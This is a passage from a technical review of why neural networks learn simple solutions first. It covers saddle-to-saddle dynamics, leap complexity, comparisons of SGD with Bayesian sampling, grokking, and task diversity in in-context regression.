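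The equation for p, without the factor π, comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which studied linear networks whose hidden units can all serve every input and output. Singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes, as in Chen and Murfet's analysis of sequences, and each mode has a strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the starting weights keep the modes from interfering, each mode follows its own copy of the equation. A mode's learning time is then roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong modes first. When the hidden layer is too narrow for all the modes, the only stable solution keeps the strongest modes.

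Saxe and colleagues checked the formula against simulations that broke its assumptions. They used 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 output features arranged in a tree of categories. Linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves closely, and so did a network with tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs. But they warn that the agreement for the nonlinear network probably depends on the problem.

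They also extended the equation to deeper networks. With L weight matrices and equal starting weights, and with the factor π added again, it becomes

dp/dt = Lπp^(2 − 2/L)(s − p).

Growth near zero is even slower in networks with more layers. Starting from p₀ = 0.001, with s = 1 and π = 1, p takes 3.5 units of time to reach half its final value with two matrices and 15.5 with four.

### From saddle to saddle

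Most networks do not keep separate weights for each task. Zhang and colleagues explain the stages in a much wider class of networks by counting units. A unit is a hidden neuron in an ordinary layer, a kernel (a small filter that slides over the input) in a convolutional layer, or a head (a component that combines information from different positions in a sequence) in an attention layer.

The argument starts with a network too narrow for its data. Suppose a network with one unit has reached its best solution, where the gradient is zero. Adding a second unit with the same incoming weights and splitting the first unit's outgoing weight between the two, say 30% and 70%, leaves the output unchanged and every gradient at zero. In many networks, adding a unit whose weights are all zero also works. The best one-unit solution therefore reappears as a point of zero gradient in every wider network of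 the same design. Because a wider network can usually do better, this point is typically a saddle. In deep linear networks, it is always a saddle when the narrow solution is not the best possible, and in other networks it is a saddle under mild conditions.

Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical throughout training. In suitable networks, a unit with all its weights at zero stays there. If the weights of two ReLU units are proportional, they stay proportional, and in a linear network any linear dependence among the units persists. A network with a hundred identical units therefore behaves like a network with one unit, however long it trains. Zhang and colleagues call such a set of weight settings an invariant manifold, because gradient flow that starts on it never leaves it.

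Each stage of training starts near a saddle, where the network effectively uses h units and the weights change slowly. A small deviation grows and breaks one of the equalities that made some units act as one. The weights then move along a path close to the manifold with h + 1 effective units, and the loss drops. They slow down again near the best solution on that manifold, which is usually the next saddle. The network can eventually leave a saddle because random starting weights lie near these manifolds rather than exactly on them.

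This theory measures complexity by the number of effective units, because during each plateau the network computes something a narrower network could also compute, and each drop in the loss adds one or a few effective units. In a linear network this number is the rank, and in a one-dimensional ReLU network it is the number of kinks in the graph. One ReLU unit is enough to copy a bit. Parity of seven bits zigzags between 0 and 1 as the number of ones increases, and a direct construction uses seven units, one for the initial rise and one for each of the six turns.

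However, a stage does not always correspond to a single task. It does in the example with separate weights, where each task needs exactly one unit. In other cases, a unit may serve two tasks, or a task may need several stages.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the zero-gradient points and the manifolds exist in both shallow and deep networks. Their claim that training moves from one saddle to the next is less firmly established. They support it with an analysis of early growth in two-layer networks, heuristic arguments about the later stages, and simulations.

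### Plateaus from the data and from the starting weights

The growing weights have to stay close to a manifold, and in Zhang and colleagues' analysis either the data or the random starting weights can keep them there.

In a linear network, the data determine which parts of a mixture are learned first. While all the weights are small, they grow exponentially along every mode, and fastest along the strongest one. All the units align with that mode together, so the weight matrix becomes approximately rank one even though every unit is active. If the weights start at size ε, the rest of the weights have a size of about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) when the strongest mode reaches full size, where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the two strongest modes. For ε = 0.001, that size is about 0.002 if the second mode is a ninth as strong as the first. If the second mode is nine-tenths as strong, the size is about 0.5,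 and the two modes are learned almost together. In a mixture where each task has separate inputs, the product of a task's frequency and target strength takes the place of s, so there is no clear plateau between learning two tasks with similar products.

Linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention, behaves differently because each unit's contribution depends on a product of more weights. A unit's early growth resembles dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). If one unit starts at 0.01 and another at 0.009, the second is still at 0.08 when the first reaches 1. Under exponential growth, it would have reached 0.9. A small initial lead becomes a large one, and the weights end up sparse, with one large unit and the rest near zero. The next stage repeats the process with the remaining units.

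Zhang and colleagues tested this difference by simulating both kinds of network on data with three modes. Making the modes equally strong removed all of the linear network's plateaus except the first, when it escapes from near-zero weights. In linear self-attention, the plateaus became shorter but did not disappear. Adding units had little effect on the linear network but shortened the plateaus in self-attention, because with more random starting values, the leading unit starts less far ahead of the next ones.

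In an attention layer, the starting weights can cause learning to happen in stages even when the data favor no part of the mixture over another. The fact that a network learned in stages is therefore weak evidence that the part it learned first was simpler or more common.

Plateaus can also occur when training doesn't start near a saddle. When Zhang and colleagues gave a linear network large, low-rank starting weights with a small perturbation, the loss fell immediately and the plateaus came later. They occurred because the weights began close to a manifold with too few effective units.

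### Finding the inputs that matter

When only a few coordinates of a long input matter, the network has to find them first, which is much easier for some targets than others. Counting units doesn't account for this difficulty. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, introduced the leap, a measure of complexity for this problem.

They consider inputs with d coordinates, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and compare these two targets:

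- the staircase, z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄
- the parity, z₁z₂z₃z₄

When bits are written as ±1, a product of bits is a parity, because its sign depends on whether the number of −1s is odd or even. Both targets have degree four and depend on the same four coordinates, whose positions aren't built into the network.

The leap is the largest number of new coordinates that any one product adds when the products are listed in the order that keeps this number as small as possible. The staircase has a leap of 1 because it adds one coordinate at a time, and the parity has a leap of 4 because it adds four at once. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, ignoring logarithmic factors, SGD needs a number of steps of order d^(L − 1) for a leap L of at least 2, and of order d for a leap of 1. For d = 100, that means on the order of a hundred steps for the staircase and a million for the parity.

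The difference comes from the gradient at the start of training. For a product of k coordinates, the signal towards each relevant coordinate has a size of about d^(−(k − 1)/2), which is 0.001 for the parity with d = 100. The parity has no simpler terms that the network could learn first. The staircase includes the single term z₁, whose signal does not shrink as d grows. Once the network responds to z₁, the product z₁z₂ is about as easy to detect as a single coordinate, and each later term becomes easier to detect in the same way after the network learns the one before it.

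Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 hidden neurons on inputs with 100 coordinates. The target was a sum of four products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 coordinates. The network learned the products in that order, with a plateau before each. They found similar stages in five-layer residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. For a sum of products of 1, 3 and 6 coordinates, the stages became more distinct as the number of input coordinates, d, rose from 50 to 400.

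For a mixture, the main consequence is that an easy task can speed up the learning of a hard one. Imagine that the seven bits of the copying and parity tasks are hidden among many irrelevant ones, and that both tasks are equally frequent. With a flag z₀ of +1 for copying and −1 for parity, the target is

½(z₁ + z₀z₁ + z₁z₂⋯z₇ − z₀z₁z₂⋯z₇).

Parity alone has a leap of 7, but the mixture has a leap of 6 because the network learns the flag and the first bit from the copying task. If the conjecture holds for this target, the number of steps falls from the order of d⁶ to the order of d⁵. Adding tasks that involve two of the bits, then three, and so on would reduce it much further.

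Leap complexity also separates a task's complexity from its rarity, which the two-layer linear model cannot do. The conjectured exponent of d in the training time depends on which products the target contains, not on the size of their coefficients. If making a task rarer only shrinks its coefficients, it multiplies the training time by a constant, whereas a larger leap multiplies it by a power of d. With enough irrelevant inputs, the network should then learn a common task with a large leap after a rare task with a small one.

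The conjecture covers fully connected networks in general, apart from some exceptional choices of coefficients, while the proof covers only particular sums of products on Gaussian inputs in two-layer networks. For the proof, Abbe and colleagues also had to train the layers one after the other and limit the size of the weights. They assume a fresh example at every step, and conjecture that a network that reuses its examples could learn the four-bit parity from about d² of them instead of d³.

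### Training that ends at a simple solution

In all these accounts, the network eventually learns the complex part. In the linear model, for instance, p keeps rising until it reaches s, so a network fails to learn the rare task only if training stops during the plateau. But *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) describes a case where the network never leaves a simple solution, even though it has enough units to fit the training data perfectly.

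The data follow a linear rule plus random noise. The network has two layers of ReLU units and very small starting weights. At first, the units rotate much faster than they grow. The pull on each unit is an average of label times input over the examples that activate it. With few examples, this average can pull units in many different directions. With many examples, it is close to its expected value, and only two directions remain, one along the linear rule and one against it. Units gather around one or the other depending on the sign of their outgoing weights.

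From then on, each group behaves like a single neuron, so the network behaves like one with two hidden units. Each group fits the best straight line to the examples on its side of the origin, and together they compute an almost linear function. Fitting the noise would take units that point in many other directions, and none are left. Boursier and Flammarion prove, under restrictive assumptions about the inputs and the starting weights, that this happens at any width once the number of examples exceeds the order of d³ log d, where d is the number of input dimensions.

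Boursier and Flammarion's experiments dropped some of those assumptions, using Gaussian inputs and starting weights. In five dimensions, the networks fitted the noise perfectly when the training set was small and stopped doing so at around 3,000 examples. In ten dimensions, the threshold was near 25,000. That is about eight times as high, which is consistent with a cubic law, though they ran few experiments in ten dimensions. Above the threshold, the loss on new data came close to that of the best linear fit. A few units never joined either group, and late in training they grew to fit a handful of individual examples.

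The networks here never fit the noise, whereas those in the early experiments on label noise eventually did. More data rule out the more complex solution here, but this is not the reverse of the Bayesian crossover, because the extra complexity only fits noise and does not improve accuracy on new data.

The theorem shows that gradient descent may not reach a solution even when the network has enough units for it. It does not show that a network would permanently skip a rare task. Unlike noise, the examples of a rare task share a rule, so they would add their own consistent pull on the units, which the theorem doesn't cover.

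*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves a simplicity bias without assumptions about the structure of the data. The proof relies on a function that depends on the data but not on the number of neurons, and that approximates the training dynamics while the weights are small. The proof does not identify the features that the network learns.

### Larger weights, deeper networks and other optimizers

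Most of these results assume small starting weights, a shallow network and gradient flow. Practical training often departs from all three.

Increasing the starting weights removes the plateaus before it changes the order in which the tasks are learned. In the two-task model with p₀ = 0.1, the frequent task is half learned after 1.2 units of time and the rare task after 11. There is hardly any plateau left, but the frequent task still leads by a factor of nine. The order can change if the tasks start from different points, as they may after earlier training on other data. The rare task would have to start at p = 0.32 to reach the halfway point at the same time as a frequent task that starts at p = 0.001. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, linear networks with intermediate starting weights still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity, with weaker plateaus.

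When a network's width approaches infinity and its weights are scaled suitably, its internal features hardly change during training, so it behaves like a kernel method, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) points out that such networks also have a strong simplicity bias for common architectures, but that their features at the start of training determine this bias. A preference for simple functions therefore doesn't require saddle points.

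Learning the easy terms first helps a network learn the hard ones only if it can change its features, so this benefit disappears in the kernel limit. Abbe and colleagues prove that a kernel method needs on the order of d⁴ examples to learn any target of degree four, so the staircase is no easier for it than the parity.

The type of unit also matters. Tanh units with small weights are nearly linear, so in a two-layer network they line up in one direction early in training. But tanh units with proportional weights do not stay proportional, so Zhang and colleagues do not expect training to move regularly from saddle to saddle. The tanh network that closely followed Saxe and colleagues' curves may have been a favorable case. Boursier and Flammarion's result also depends on ReLU units, because units with a smooth activation do not lose directions in the same way.

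Learning in stages is easier to observe in deep networks than to prove. Zhang and colleagues saw stages in many of the deep networks they simulated, but cannot yet say which layer gains a unit at each stage. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) deals with the first escape from a saddle and reports a bias towards low-rank weights there.

Changing the optimizer can even change the order in which the network learns the tasks. Adam divides each weight's step by the root mean square of its recent gradients. In the model with separate weights, if every batch contains the whole training set, a low task frequency π shrinks the gradient and its root mean square equally, so the frequency cancels and the network learns both tasks together, with no long plateau. If each batch is a single example, the rare task's gradient is zero in nine batches out of ten. Its average is proportional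 to π but its root mean square is proportional to √π, so the speed of learning depends on √π, and the gap between the two tasks shrinks from ninefold to about threefold.

Muon, a newer optimizer, updates a weight matrix by about the same amount in every direction. In a linear network, that would remove the advantage of the strong modes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) examines how much the choice of optimizer affects simplicity bias.

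## How far gradient descent behaves like Bayesian inference or random sampling

The Bayesian argument describes a learner that receives more and more examples. Training usually follows a single path on a fixed set of examples as the number of steps grows. The free-energy formula has no terms for steps, starting weights or learning rates, so a crossover at n = 500 examples does not predict a crossover at step 500.

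In practice, gradient descent might still arrive at each function about as often as random sampling of the weights would. It might also pass through the same solutions, in the same order, as a Bayesian learner given more and more data. Researchers have tested both possibilities, with mixed results.

### When noisy training would sample the posterior

Gradient descent matches Bayesian sampling exactly in one idealized case, when every step also adds random noise that is equally strong in all directions and everywhere in parameter space. The network's parameters then eventually spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The sampler used to estimate the LLC relies on this. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that SGD would follow the same equation if its own noise had these properties, and would sample the posterior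 if the noise also had the right strength. The chance of ending in a given minimum would then be proportional to the total posterior probability of the region around it.

The noise in SGD comes from the random choice of examples, and it does not have these properties. At the saddle in the previous section's two-task model, the gradient is zero on every example, so no batch can move the network away. Uniform noise would move it away immediately. SGD's noise also disappears once the network has learned the task, since no example then produces an error.

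*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) argues that SGD with a constant learning rate first moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it, and that with suitable settings the points it visits approximate samples from the posterior. This result only describes behavior near one optimum. It doesn't explain which optimum the network reaches, which is what matters for simplicity bias.

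### Counting the functions that training finds

The work on random networks needed a link to trained ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues supplied it by assuming, informally, that SGD samples the weights with zero training error almost uniformly. Under that assumption, a theorem limits the expected error ε on new data:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

Here m is the number of training examples, P is the probability that a random network fits all of them, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a P of e⁻¹⁰⁰ would guarantee an error below about 10.5%. If a random network did no better than coin flips on two classes, P would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the error bound would be about 50%, which is worthless. Without the assumption, the theorem covers only a learner that draws its weights at random.

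Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They trained it on 10,000 images until it first made no training errors, then recorded its answers on 100 test images. Each possible list of 100 answers counted as one function, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions. They repeated the training a million times from new random weights and counted how often each function appeared.

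Drawing random weights until a network happens to fit 10,000 images would take far too long, so they used a Gaussian process for the random-sampling side of the comparison. This is a probability distribution over functions, and it exactly matches random networks whose layers are infinitely wide. They conditioned it on the training data and drew a million functions from it.

The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for each function typically agreed within a factor of ten, which is close given that the average function has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations, some weaker, for images of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD.

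The agreement was much weaker when they replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones.

| | Clean labels | 20% random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Number of test images | 100 | 50 |
| Average test error, Gaussian process | 1.61% | 5.80% |
| Average test error, trained networks | 1.88% | 13.4% |
| Gaussian-process probability on functions that both methods found | 99.96% | 99.3% |
| Trained-network probability on functions that both methods found | 97.70% | 24.3% |

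With noisy labels, training still found nearly all the functions that were likely under random sampling, but about three-quarters of the training runs ended at functions that the sampling never produced. Mingard and colleagues explain this by the size of the bias. They argue that when some functions are many orders of magnitude more probable than others, that difference outweighs everything else that influences where training ends. When the data weaken the bias, the optimizer's details matter more.

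This result is a reason for caution about mixtures. If most examples follow a simple rule and a few follow something much harder to compress, the data resemble the noisy case more than the clean one. But unlike random labels, a rare task has a rule, so the experiment does not establish what happens to rare tasks.

The close match on clean labels is also less surprising than it seems from the figure of 10³⁰. Mingard and colleagues found that mistakes on different test images were roughly independent, so they could estimate a function's probability by multiplying the individual images' error rates. To a first approximation, the two methods agree because their error rates are similar on each of about 100 images. Small test sets were unavoidable, because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed.

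Not every method matches SGD this closely. Mingard and colleagues also tried the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent with tiny steps in infinitely wide networks. Its average error was 1.69%, between those of the other two methods, but the functions it found covered only 65.8% of the probability for SGD.

Training settings also affected the results. With the Adam optimizer and a cross-entropy loss, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. With a squared-error loss, larger batches improved accuracy instead. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order, which is fair when explaining why networks generalize at all. But when a task supplies only 1% of the examples, a shift of one or two percentage points may be the whole difference between learning the task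 and not learning it.

The Gaussian process leaves out feature learning because its average prediction is a kernel method, so it would not reproduce SGD's advantage on Abbe and colleagues' staircase target. Random sampling of a finite network might do better than the kernel, but it is far too slow to test on such a target. The closest agreement therefore comes from problems where feature learning probably matters little.

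Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the journal version of the 2023 paper on random networks, used a problem small enough to avoid the Gaussian process. They predicted how complex the learned function would be for networks with seven binary inputs. For each level of complexity K, the prediction was proportional to

P(K) × (1 − ε_K)^m,

where P(K) is the chance that a random network computes some function of that complexity, and ε_K is the error of the most accurate functions at that level (they averaged over the best five). The second factor is the chance that such a function fits all m training examples. With m = 64, a function that is wrong on one of the 128 inputs survives with a probability of 0.6, and one that is wrong on a tenth of them with a probability of 0.001.

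This prediction uses no quantities from training, yet it reproduced the main trends in 1,000 trained networks, for three target functions, several sizes of training set, and both the strongly and the weakly biased starting weights. This is better evidence than the digit experiment that random sampling predicts the function a network ends up with, because the prediction also holds when the researchers change the prior. The prediction applies only to the moment when a network first fits its training data, not to the order in which the network learned. Mingard and colleagues also accept that SGD may add its own biases, and they suggest that much of the recent progress in large models probably comes from such biases.

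### Two kinds of transition in one small network

To compare the order of solutions, researchers need a network in which they can both compute the Bayesian transitions and observe the ones that occur in training. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies such a network, which is trained to reproduce six numbers after compressing them into two hidden units. In each example, one number is random, between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero. The data are in effect a mixture of six equally frequent tasks, one for each position.

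The network assigns each position an arrow in a plane, and the solutions are regular polygons. In a 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth position. In a 6-gon, all six positions have an arrow. Chen and colleagues call an intermediate solution the 5⁺-gon.

| Solution | Output for the sixth position | Learning coefficient λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
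| 5-gon | always zero | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | always 1/12, its average | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | depends on the input | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Going from the 5-gon to the 6-gon fixes three parameters that were free, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and one bias, and each adds ½ to λ. Ignoring one position adds 1/18, or 0.056, to the loss, but going to the 6-gon lowers the loss by only 0.021, because six arrows interfere with each other more than five do.

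The free-energy formula predicted that the posterior would switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at about n = 600. Chen and colleagues drew samples from the actual posterior, using ten data sets at each value of n, and saw the switch between 600 and 700. This is one of the few direct checks of the formula at a realistic, finite n. They could not classify the samples reliably below n = 400, so the check is uninformative there.

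They also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the loss values of the same family of polygons, and the estimated LLC rose as the loss fell. The two processes match to the extent that both move through the same family of solutions, from simple and inaccurate ones to complex and accurate ones.

But in these runs SGD never went from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the clearest transition in the posterior. With 1,000 examples, a Bayesian learner would already prefer the 6-gon. SGD went from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon instead. The 5⁺-gon has the same λ as the 6-gon and a higher loss, so the two leading terms of the formula don't favor it over the 6-gon at any n. It may be easier to reach. It needs only one output to settle at its average, while the 6-gon needs the five arrows to move closer together and make room for another. Chen and colleagues say the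 missing transition may still occur, but with a low probability per step.

They propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some n, though the posterior may also make moves that training does not. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two. The evidence is also limited because they didn't start training in the usual way. They began one set of runs near a 4-gon, to make the transitions easy to see, and the other at samples from the posterior for n = 100.

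### Changing the network and changing the optimizer

If the bias comes mainly from random sampling, changing the prior should change what the network learns, even with the same optimizer. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed the prior by replacing the ReLU with activation functions fitted to each problem. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted that function to improve accuracy on held-out data.

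The fitted activation functions helped little with image classification, and those that started from a ReLU ended close to GeLU, a smooth variant already in common use. They helped much more when the network predicted the class as a number, and on many tabular data sets. In these cases the networks computed more complex functions, as measured by how much the output varies along a line between two examples. Random changes to the weights near one such solution also gave more complex functions than they did in a ReLU network, so complex functions filled more of the nearby parameter space, as they must if the sampling account is correct.

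They also joined a handwritten digit and a small photograph into one image, with both halves indicating the same class. The ReLU network relied only on the digit and did no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. The same kind of network did use the photograph when it had an activation function fitted for photographs.

Teney and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias is not an inevitable effect of SGD. Their experiment supports that, but it doesn't show that SGD is irrelevant, because a new activation function changes the gradients as well as the prior. Also, with enough training, the networks went back to relying mainly on the simple features, even though the data and activation function stayed the same.

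Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, kept the network and changed the optimizer. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) takes a small step uphill, of length ρ, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. They studied linear self-attention, which has to infer a linear rule from a list of examples and learns one direction of the input at a time. Write s for the variance of the inputs along a direction and v for the size of the weights that handle it. Early in training, with suitable units of time,

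dv/dt = s²v² for gradient descent, and

dv/dt = s²v² − (2ρ/√3)s²v for SAM.

In their simulations, the drops in the loss were more evenly spaced under SAM, and the median test loss over 25 runs was lower. They measure evenness by the entropy of the shares of training time that the directions take. With two directions, the entropy is 0.33 if one takes 10% of the time and the other 90%, and 0.69 if they take equal shares.

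The equations explain only part of this. The factor s² multiplies both terms, so at a given v, SAM slows strong and weak directions in the same proportion. Within this approximation, any evening-out has to come from differences in how large the weights must become. The main point still holds in the simulations, because the timing differs between the two optimizers even though the posterior is identical.

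Gangavarapu and colleagues then looked for a way to get the same effect with less computation in language models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters. They used a small model to find the examples whose loss stayed high, and repeated them more often during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose by up to 18% in relative terms. They describe the examples learned late as complex, but their method selects only on loss, so it would pick out rare types of example just as readily.

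### The greedy-learning objection

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior*, an online essay about research from 2023, turns such differences into a general objection. Its full title is *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*. The argument uses the idea of a circuit, a group of weights that together carry out one part of a computation, and runs as follows:

1. Gradient descent takes whatever step lowers the loss now, so it finds a circuit only if that circuit lowers the loss by itself.
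2. A circuit becomes exponentially harder to find as more of its parameters have to be right at the same time.
3. Once the network has a useful circuit, further training mostly adds to it and rarely replaces it.
4. Training therefore favors solutions that it can assemble from small, separately useful circuits, even if a simpler solution exists that it can't assemble in this way.

The essay compares two circuits of ten parameters each with a single circuit of twenty. As an illustration, suppose each parameter has two possible settings, one of them right. Searching for the two small circuits separately involves 1,024 combinations each, or 2,048 in total, while searching for the large circuit involves more than a million.

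This account and the Bayesian one make different predictions when a single circuit of fifteen parameters is just as accurate as the pair. The single circuit is simpler. If each fixed parameter adds ½ to λ, its coefficient is 7.5, compared with 10 for the pair, so with 1,000 examples the leading terms of the Bayesian posterior favor it by 1,000^2.5, or about 30 million to one. But the greedy learner would nearly always find the pair first, because the single circuit has 32,768 combinations to search, sixteen times as many as the pair.

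Leap complexity supports the first premise, since it also depends on the largest number of inputs the network must combine at once, not the total. The second premise is more doubtful as a general rule, because gradient descent does not search by random guessing, and in many problems the gradient gives useful information about each parameter before the others are right. The essay itself qualifies the third premise by noting that a network with too few parameters may overwrite old circuits.

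Its main experiment used images that combined a handwritten digit with a pattern, both indicating the same class from 0 to 9. The researchers designed the two problems to be about equally complex, with an effective dimension of roughly 100 each. The network learned both at comparable rates, although either would have been enough. When the researchers moved the weights to disable one circuit and keep the other, the whole network's loss rose, so the second circuit was not redundant.

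The essay explains why with a calculation. Suppose that each circuit is certain about 90% of the images and guesses among ten classes on the rest, and that the two circuits fail independently. One circuit alone has a loss of 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23. Together they fail on only 1% of the images, so the loss is 0.023.

But a Bayesian learner would also favor adding the second circuit. If the circuit adds 50 to λ (half the effective dimension) and reduces the loss by 0.21 per example, the learner would start to favor it at about 1,800 examples, far fewer than the 60,000 training images in MNIST. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the two accounts. Doing so would require a problem that has both a solution made of parts and a simpler solution that can't be divided.

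A defender of the Bayesian view can also reply that a degenerate region, one with a low λ, also slows gradient descent. Gradient flow takes 2.3 units of time to reduce the loss w² (λ = 1/2) from 1 to 0.0001, and 20.8 units to do the same for w⁸ (λ = 1/8). Training would then stay near simple solutions for longer, much as the posterior favors them when n is small. The resemblance is only partial, since the slopes and the learning rate determine how long training stays near a solution, while n and λ determine the weight of a region in the posterior.

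The shape of the loss in the digit-and-pattern network suggests that this slowing need not stop training. The researchers found sloping valleys that led down to the point where the network uses both circuits. They had expected flat valleys, in which the network could use one circuit alone without a higher loss. According to the essay, SGD would get stuck in a flat valley after learning the first circuit.

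A second experiment, on modular addition, fits the greedy account less well. Circuits formed one after another, but two or three often appeared almost together. The essay does not explain this clustering, which would be unlikely if each circuit formed independently by chance.

### Grokking, where memorization comes first

Modular addition is also the standard setting for grokking. A network trained to compute a + b modulo p on part of the addition table memorizes that part first, and answers correctly on the rest only much later. If the general rule is simpler than the memorized answers, the network seems to learn the two solutions in the reverse of the order that simplicity bias would suggest.

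The free-energy formula does not predict the delay. The number of training examples, n, stays fixed during that time. The memorizing and general solutions both fit the training set almost perfectly, so their accuracy terms nearly cancel and the formula favors the one with the lower λ. If that is the general solution, a Bayesian learner with the same examples would choose it from the start. If it is the memorizing solution, the leading terms do not predict a later switch to the general one.

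The greedy account better explains why networks memorize first. Storing one more answer lowers the loss immediately, whereas a general circuit may help only when several of its pieces are in place. The later shift to a general circuit needs further explanation, because there is little left to gain once the training loss is close to zero. Some pressure still has to move the weights, such as the small remaining loss, the noise in the batches, or a penalty on large weights.

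*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tries to add time to the formula. It borrows a law from chemistry, in which the duration of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy, and uses the change in free energy between memorizing and generalizing as that energy. Of 500 networks trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 53, 168 grokked. The logarithm of the delay was only weakly related to the change in free energy. The paper counts the negative slope as support, although its formula as written implies a positive one. A repeat with 60 networks of the kind that Chen and colleagues studied was inconclusive, because the sign of the slope depended on the method of detecting transitions.

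The chemical law also uses a different quantity, the height of the barrier between two states rather than the difference between them. The paper leaves a way to estimate such barriers to future work. Without those estimates, the theory can rank the two solutions but cannot explain why some networks switch early, some late and some not at all.

The memorizing solution may not even have the higher λ. In an experiment on sine waves, which the paper mentions only in a footnote, a wide ReLU network that memorized had a lower estimated LLC than a small generalizing model built from sine functions. Because the two models had different architectures, the comparison does not show which solution a single network would tend to learn.

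Teney and colleagues nearly removed the delay by changing the activation function. For addition modulo 27, a network with a fitted function converged about ten times faster than a ReLU network, with hardly any gap between training and test accuracy. The fitted functions for modular addition resembled sine waves, with a frequency that varied with the modulus. Addition modulo p repeats every p steps, so a periodic unit can express the general rule easily, while ReLU units have to build it from straight pieces. This suggests that ReLU networks memorize first at least partly because the general rule is not simple for them. Some of the networks with fitted functions lost test accuracy later in training, unlike the ReLU networks that had grokked, and Teney and colleagues have no explanation for the difference.

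## Task-diversity experiments in which a general solution precedes memorization

Networks trained on a mixture of many similar tasks often show the reverse of grokking. They first learn a method that works for any task in the family, then lose it as they specialize in the tasks in the training mixture. Researchers study this by varying the task diversity (the number of distinct tasks in the mixture) and comparing the network with mathematically ideal versions of the general and specialized solutions.

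The experiments use transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. A transformer can adapt to a new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning.

### Two ideal ways to solve a regression problem

For in-context linear regression, each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, u. The network reads a sequence of 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a random list of eight numbers and y is u·x plus noise of variance σ² = 0.125. At each position, it must predict y from x and the earlier pairs.

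Before training, the researchers draw M tasks from a normal distribution and keep them fixed. Each training sequence uses one of these tasks at random, so every task has a frequency of 1/M. They then test the network on new tasks drawn from the same distribution.

The generalizing solution is ridge regression, which estimates u from the context alone:

û = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY.

The rows of X are the inputs so far, and Y lists their answers. The term σ²I keeps the estimate close to zero while there are few pairs. The training tasks do not appear in the formula, so it works equally well for any task.

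The memorizing solution keeps a table of the M training tasks and weights each one by how well it explains the pairs so far:

û = Σₘ pₘuₘ, with pₘ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − uₘ·xⱼ)²/(2σ²)).

Ridge regression and the memorizing predictor are both Bayesian, but they have different priors. Ridge regression treats the task u as a new draw from the normal distribution, while the memorizing predictor treats it as one of the M stored tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, showed that the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training mixture for any finite M. Ridge regression is best only when every sequence has a new task.

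The memorizing predictor's advantage lies mostly in the early positions. Before the first complete pair, ridge regression can only predict zero. The memorizing predictor uses the average of its M stored tasks, which lowers the expected squared error by 8/M, or 8 for one task and 0.06 for 128. By a rough calculation, it can identify one of 128 tasks after three or four pairs, whereas ridge regression needs about eight pairs to determine eight unknown numbers. The gap narrows as M grows, and the two predictors coincide as M approaches infinity.

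### From ridge regression to memorization in one training run

Raventós and colleagues compared fully trained transformers with the two ideal predictors. Below a certain number of tasks, called the task-diversity threshold, the transformers behaved like the memorizing predictor, and above it they behaved like ridge regression. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, tracked the loss on new tasks during training and found that at intermediate task diversity it first fell and then rose. They suspected that a bias towards simplicity caused the early general solution.

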